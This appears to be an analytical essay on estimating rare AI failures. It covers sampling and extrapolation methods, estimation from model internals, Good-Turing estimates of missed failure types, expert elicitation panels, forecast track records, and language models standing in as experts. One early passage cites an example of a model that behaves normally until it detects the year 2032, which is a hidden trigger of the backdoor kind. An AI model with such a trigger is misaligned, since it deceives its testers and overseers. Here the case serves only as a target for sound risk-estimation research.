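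Importance sampling assumes that the modified model can produce every kind of harmful answer that the original can. If the original gives one harmful answer once in a million tries and another twice in a million, but the modified model never gives the second, the estimate will be one in a million when the true rate is three in a million. Importance sampling can therefore miss a type of failure, just as extrapolation can.

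*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the two methods. It uses importance sampling to estimate the risk of individual requests, then extreme value theory to forecast the risk of new ones. Its data consist of 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. The deployment set was only about 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, which made the extrapolation much easier than forecasting for a hundred times as many inputs.

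Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without needing a modified one. They periodically shift sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. This depends on some early sign of harm, so it should help less with answers that turn harmful without warning.

### Estimating from inside the model

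Some failures may have triggers that testers are very unlikely to sample. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, hopes to estimate the risk of such failures from a model's internal workings. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes methods that don't require anyone to find an input that causes the failure.

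*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simple version of the problem in small language models. It estimates how often random inputs make a model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. One of its methods records the model's internal state for each of n inputs and splits each state into a part that favors the token and a remainder. Pairing every such part with every remainder gives n² artificial states, so 1,000 inputs yield a million. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

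*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested such methods on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because the two parts it recombined weren't really independent.

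Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a model's internal state has a 10% chance of passing each of six successive thresholds, given that it passed the previous one, the chance of passing all six is one in a million. The method relies on an accurate model of the distribution of internal states. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because most of its errors were overestimates.

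An organization that ranks threats should be careful about using an overestimate as a safety margin. If the estimator inflates some types of threat more than others, those types will draw attention away from threats that are actually more likely.

All of this evidence concerns single tokens in models with one to four layers, and predicting whether an AI agent will break into a company's network is a very different task. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for estimating rare events typically look for specific features of the output, consider only one prompt at a time, or need access to the model's internals.

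### Estimating how much the test missed

Testers can also estimate what share of deployment inputs will be of types that the test didn't contain. They can do this with the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on wartime code breaking, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). The formula is

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / cases examined

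If many types of input appear only once in a test, many similarly rare types probably didn't appear at all. Suppose testers sort 1,000 random inputs into types and 20 types occur once. The estimated share of future inputs whose types were absent from the test is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, which is about 2,000 of the next 100,000.

The estimate assumes that test inputs are independent random draws from the same source as deployment inputs, which red-team attacks are not. An attacker that repeats its successes will produce few one-off types, so its narrow search will lead to a low estimate of what is missing. The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide the types, since narrower categories are more likely to occur only once.

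The estimate is too imprecise to rule out very rare failure types. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a bound on its error. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and about 5 points for 10,000. Actual errors are often much smaller, but even an estimate of zero would not rule out a failure type that occurs once in 10,000 inputs.

An extension called the Good–Toulmin estimate predicts how many new types will appear in a further sample, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes. If the new sample is t times the size of the old one, the prediction is

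t × (types seen once) − t² × (types seen twice) + t³ × (types seen three times) − …

With 20 types seen once and 8 seen twice, 100 more inputs (t = 0.1) should reveal about two new types. But for 100,000 more inputs, t is 100 and the first two terms are 2,000 and −80,000. Later terms can be larger still, so the formula is useless for extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment.

A type can also appear in the test but have too few examples for a reliable estimate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to estimate the share of deployment cases that fall into types with fewer examples than a set minimum. Developers could use this figure to decide where to collect more data or when a model should decline to predict.

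These counts don't measure how dangerous the unseen types are. In the grid experiment, the type most likely to be missing from the test made up only about 0.15% of the grids, but it contained all the traps.

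## Can expert judgement fill the gaps in the record?

People may have reason to expect a type of threat that has never appeared in an incident record or a test. Engineers know which parts of a system nobody has tested, and investigators hear about cases that never become public. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain probability judgments from such people and combine them.

### Asking a panel

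Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, developed the best-known procedure, Delphi, in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe how it works:

1. The experts read the same briefing, and each one writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without consulting the others.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, including the reasoning behind unusually high and low estimates.
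3. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.

Three rounds typically take three to four months. A risk assessment of five US nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified form of Delphi. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes how experts first investigate the question alone and give a private estimate. They then see the group's estimates, discuss them with a facilitator and each give a second anonymous estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to produce agreement, so an analyst combines the final estimates mathematically.

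For each IDEA question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the ranges to the same level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2%, and she is 60% confident that the truth is between 1% and 4%. A common adjustment multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/60, which gives a 90% range of 0.5% to 5%.

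*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test in which 76 participants, in eight groups, estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could compare the answers with what happened, and present the protocol as a practical way to improve judgments.

### Weighting two experts

Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst can check. Suppose a city wants to know how often a new type of elevator brake will fail. An inspector and an engineer first answer 20 calibration questions, such as how many brake faults another city recorded last year. For each question, they give three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

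| True answers that fell | Expected | Inspector | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest value | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Between the lowest and middle values | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Between the middle and highest values | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Above the highest value | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Calibration score** | | 0.828 | 0.105 |
| **Information score** | | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| **Calibration × information** | | 0.828 | 0.168 |
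| **Weight** | | 83% | 17% |

The calibration score is a p-value, as *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* explains. It is roughly the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a split at least this far from the expected one. To find it, the analyst calculates

D = 2 × 20 × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

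where each s is the share of answers that fell in an interval and each p is the expected share. D is 0.9 for the inspector and 6.1 for the engineer, and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts these values to the scores in the table.

The information score, which this example assumes, is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could earn a good score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The two scores together determine the weights, as *In and out of sample validation for structured expert judgment* (Nane, Hanea and Cooke, 2018) describes.

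If the inspector now puts the brake's yearly chance of failure at 4% and the engineer puts it at 1%, the combined estimate is 2.5% with equal weights and 3.5% with the performance weights. Calibration usually affects the performance weights more than information does. If nine of the answers had fallen outside the engineer's ranges instead of six, her weight would have been about 0.2%.

In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of the 33 when researchers scored both on the questions they had used to set the weights.

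That test favors performance weighting. A harder test sets the weights using some of the questions and scores the panel on the rest. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* did this for a panel on the spread of invasive fish in Lake Erie. Performance weighting did somewhat worse than in the first test but still beat equal weighting.

Equal weighting would be reasonable if experts' scores differed only by luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, tested whether they do by randomly scrambling panels so that no scrambled expert was consistently better than another. Scores in the real panels varied more than this kind of luck could explain. Some experts therefore seem to be reliably better, at least on questions like those used to set the weights. But an engineer who is good at estimating ordinary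 fault counts may be no better than others at judging a failure that nobody has seen.

### How a judgment enters a model

A panel's estimate can serve as the starting assumption in shrinkage, which earlier came from similar hazards. Suppose the panel's judgment is worth 1 incident in 200 exposures, and the city then records no incidents in 100 exposures. The record alone gives a rate of zero, but combining the two gives

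(1 + 0) / (200 + 100) = 0.33%

The result also depends on how strongly the panel holds its view. The starting assumptions in this table all have the same rate, 0.5%, but different strengths:

| Starting assumption | Score after 0 incidents in 100 | Score after 3 incidents in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (record alone) | 0% | 3% |
| 0.1 incidents in 20 | 0.08% | 2.6% |
| 1 incident in 200 | 0.33% | 1.3% |
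| 10 incidents in 2,000 | 0.48% | 0.62% |

A strong assumption keeps a real threat from being dropped after a quiet period, but it also keeps a wrong estimate in place after three incidents.

An analyst can work out how strong an expert's view is from the range the expert gives. If an expert expects a rate of 0.5% on average and is 90% sure that it is below about 1.2%, the view is equivalent to a record of roughly 1 incident in 200 cases. If the expert is instead 90% sure that the rate is below about 0.7%, the view is equivalent to roughly 10 incidents in 2,000 cases.

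However, an expert's best guess can be far from the average rate they would expect for a rare hazard. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that experts tend to report the value they think most likely, not the average of the values they consider possible. If an expert's view carries as much weight as an observed record of 2 incidents in 400 exposures, the average rate is 0.5% but the most likely rate is 0.25%. Treating the best guess as the average would halve the hazard's score.

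The method of combining experts' estimates matters too. Suppose five experts put a hazard's yearly probability at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3% and the average is 1.3%, so a prioritizer that ranks by expected harm would score the hazard more than four times as high using the average as it would using the median.

A few trial inspections, like those for hazard B's sign, can sometimes settle such a disagreement, but only for hazards that staff can inspect.

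### Why experts may share the gaps

The most serious objection to using experts is that they also learn from experience, which teaches people little about rare events. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguish decisions based on a description of the risks, such as whether to take a drug after reading its leaflet, from decisions based on experience, such as whether to back up a hard drive. People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the probabilities and too little when they learn from experience.

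In one version of the experiment, people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same for both. People tend to prefer the certain loss at first, but favor the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

Many later experiments have found a gap between decisions based on experience and those based on description, but researchers disagree about its cause. Small samples explain at least part of it, since a loss with a 1-in-20 chance is absent from 60% of ten-try samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss Fox and Hadar's proposal that sampling error explains the gap, and argue that it does not explain all of it.

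Sampling error alone could mislead a panel. If a hazard is present in 2% of cases, an investigator who has handled 50 cases has a 36% chance of never having seen it. The chance that five investigators have all missed it is less than 1% if they have separate caseloads of that size, but still 36% if they all learned from the same 50 published incidents. Extra experts therefore help most when they have seen different cases, and a panel of people who all follow the same AI news may have the same gaps as the incident databases.

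An elicitation might also overcorrect. The briefing describes the threat to the experts, so those who gave it too little weight beforehand might now give it too much.

It is also hard to tell who estimates small probabilities well. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 independent threats a 0.1% chance of happening and another gives each a 1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 90% by the first expert's estimates and 37% by the second's, so seeing none happen would be only weak evidence about which expert is right, even though their estimates differ tenfold. More questions would help, but the ones that matter most may take decades to resolve. *Improving judgments of existential risk* treats this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance.

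In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) add that extremely low estimates are hard to trust because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed.

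### Wording, reference classes and comparisons

The format of a question can greatly change the answer. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, described a public survey in a comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 300,000, than when it asked for percentages. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from lightning, which may have caused some of the difference. The survey couldn't show which format produced better estimates, since nobody knows the right answer.

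The evidence for using reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases, is stronger. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes how planners can choose a set of completed projects, find the distribution of outcomes, and place the new project within it. This counters the habit of judging a project only by its own plan, which leads people to underestimate costs and delays. In a two-year tournament on geopolitical questions, training that encouraged forecasters to use reference classes improved their accuracy. The training also taught other techniques, such as averaging several estimates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reference classes.

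Choosing a reference class also requires judgment. In the earlier elevator example, 11% of all elevators had a fault, compared with 5% of those without complaints and 20% of those with the new design. An expert would have needed to know about other new designs to estimate a rate close to 20%. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues point out that many important risks are unique and have no reference class.

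There is less evidence for comparisons between risks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that two risk models can disagree about total damage but agree on which safeguard would help most, and that this agreement is useful. That is plausible, though two models can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. For a prioritizer, the most useful comparisons would involve hazards with known rates. An expert who places an unrecorded hazard between hazards with rates of 1% and 5% gives the model a usable range.

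### From AI benchmarks to estimates of harm

Researchers have begun to use these procedures to estimate what AI test results imply about real-world risk. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, applied IDEA to one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals create malware and install it on a large company's systems. They told the experts that criminals succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI, and showed them five security puzzles of increasing difficulty from the Cybench benchmark. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

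The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood what they were asked. The discussion may have cleared up some other confusion, since one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's.

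Much of the remaining uncertainty came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. One group thought many criminals lack technical skills and would benefit a lot from such a model, while the other thought real attacks are much messier than isolated puzzles. More precise puzzle scores wouldn't resolve this, because the experts disagreed about what the scores mean.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the approach to nine types of cyberattack. Their models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value three times lower than the starting figure in the briefing, apparently because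 they had ignored it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Neither study checked its estimates of harm against outcomes. Jackson and colleagues explain that the catastrophes in such models haven't happened and that near misses are poorly documented. The models also cover only the scenarios that someone chose to include, so their totals may be too low. Experts can estimate the risk from a threat that is missing from the record, but only if someone has thought of that threat.

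### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Researchers can still check parts of a risk model, for instance by measuring in a trial how much AI helps people with a task. There is now such a trial in biology.

In July 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already scored 43.8% on that test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

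The trial tested practical skills instead. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The 77 forecasters included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

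| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The success rate with language models corresponds to about 4 of 77 people. If the superforecasters' 16% had been right, a result this low would have occurred only about 0.4% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. With only 17 of them and a single trial, this is weak evidence that subject experts generally forecast worse. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since.

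After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

A different set of forecasts made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. In 2022, a tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These four results are closer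 to one surprise than to four independent ones, because they all reflect the same rapid progress.

These forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests, while those in the biology study overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Multiplying every expert estimate by the same factor would therefore make some less accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports the use of panels. But individuals were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. The rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A prioritizer that followed it would miss every new threat, so a good average score on such questions doesn't show skill at spotting rare ones. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about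 long-term risks, so an analyst can't use the results to decide whose estimate of a remote catastrophe to trust.

### Language models as stand-in experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz had one model play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. In their first test, the panel predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on a security benchmark, given the results of other agents. With the two leading models, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the other agents' average.

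Lorenz and Fritz checked these predictions against real results, but success rates on a benchmark aren't rare events. The panel also depended heavily on knowing which agent it was judging. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, its predictions correlated negatively with the real results on two of the three benchmarks. The panelists were also overconfident, and their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

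For quantities without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz could compare the language models only with human panels. The models and panels agreed fairly well on most questions but diverged on distant or open-ended ones. The models' median estimates of sea-level rise from ice-sheet melting by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human panel's.

One disagreement came from the wording of a ransomware question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Clearer wording brought one model's estimates to within 6% of the human median.

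Murray, Quarks and colleagues also compared simulated and human experts on their ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if two of the quantities are each 70% lower, the total risk is 91% lower. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise found that five models' average risk ratings over 18 cybersecurity questions were consistently lower than those of senior and specialist human experts. It concludes that the models underestimate risk, but it compared their ratings with human ratings and not with outcomes. The human ratings could have been too high, as the experts' estimates were in the biology trial.

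The evidence about general forecasting is better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that scores predictions. According to *The copier line*, Good Judgment, a forecasting company, objected that the human scores all came from one survey in July 2024. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench hasn't yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

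Five simulated experts also provide much less variety than five people might. In the ransomware test by Lorenz and Fritz, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task. This fell to 0.5 after they received a summary of one another's responses. The same persona on two models still differed by 4.4 points. An organization that wants independent opinions should therefore use several models, although models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes.

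Jackson and colleagues describe work by Selby and others that found language models' estimates biased toward situations that are well represented in their training data. If this holds for AI harms, simulated experts may neglect the same quiet harms that news-based databases miss. Using a simulated expert's estimate as a starting assumption could also count the same evidence twice. If a model bases an estimate of 1 incident in 200 on the same 200 exposures already in the record, combining the two gives 2 in 400. The rate is still 0.5%, but it appears to rest on twice as much evidence, so it would take twice as many new cases to correct it.
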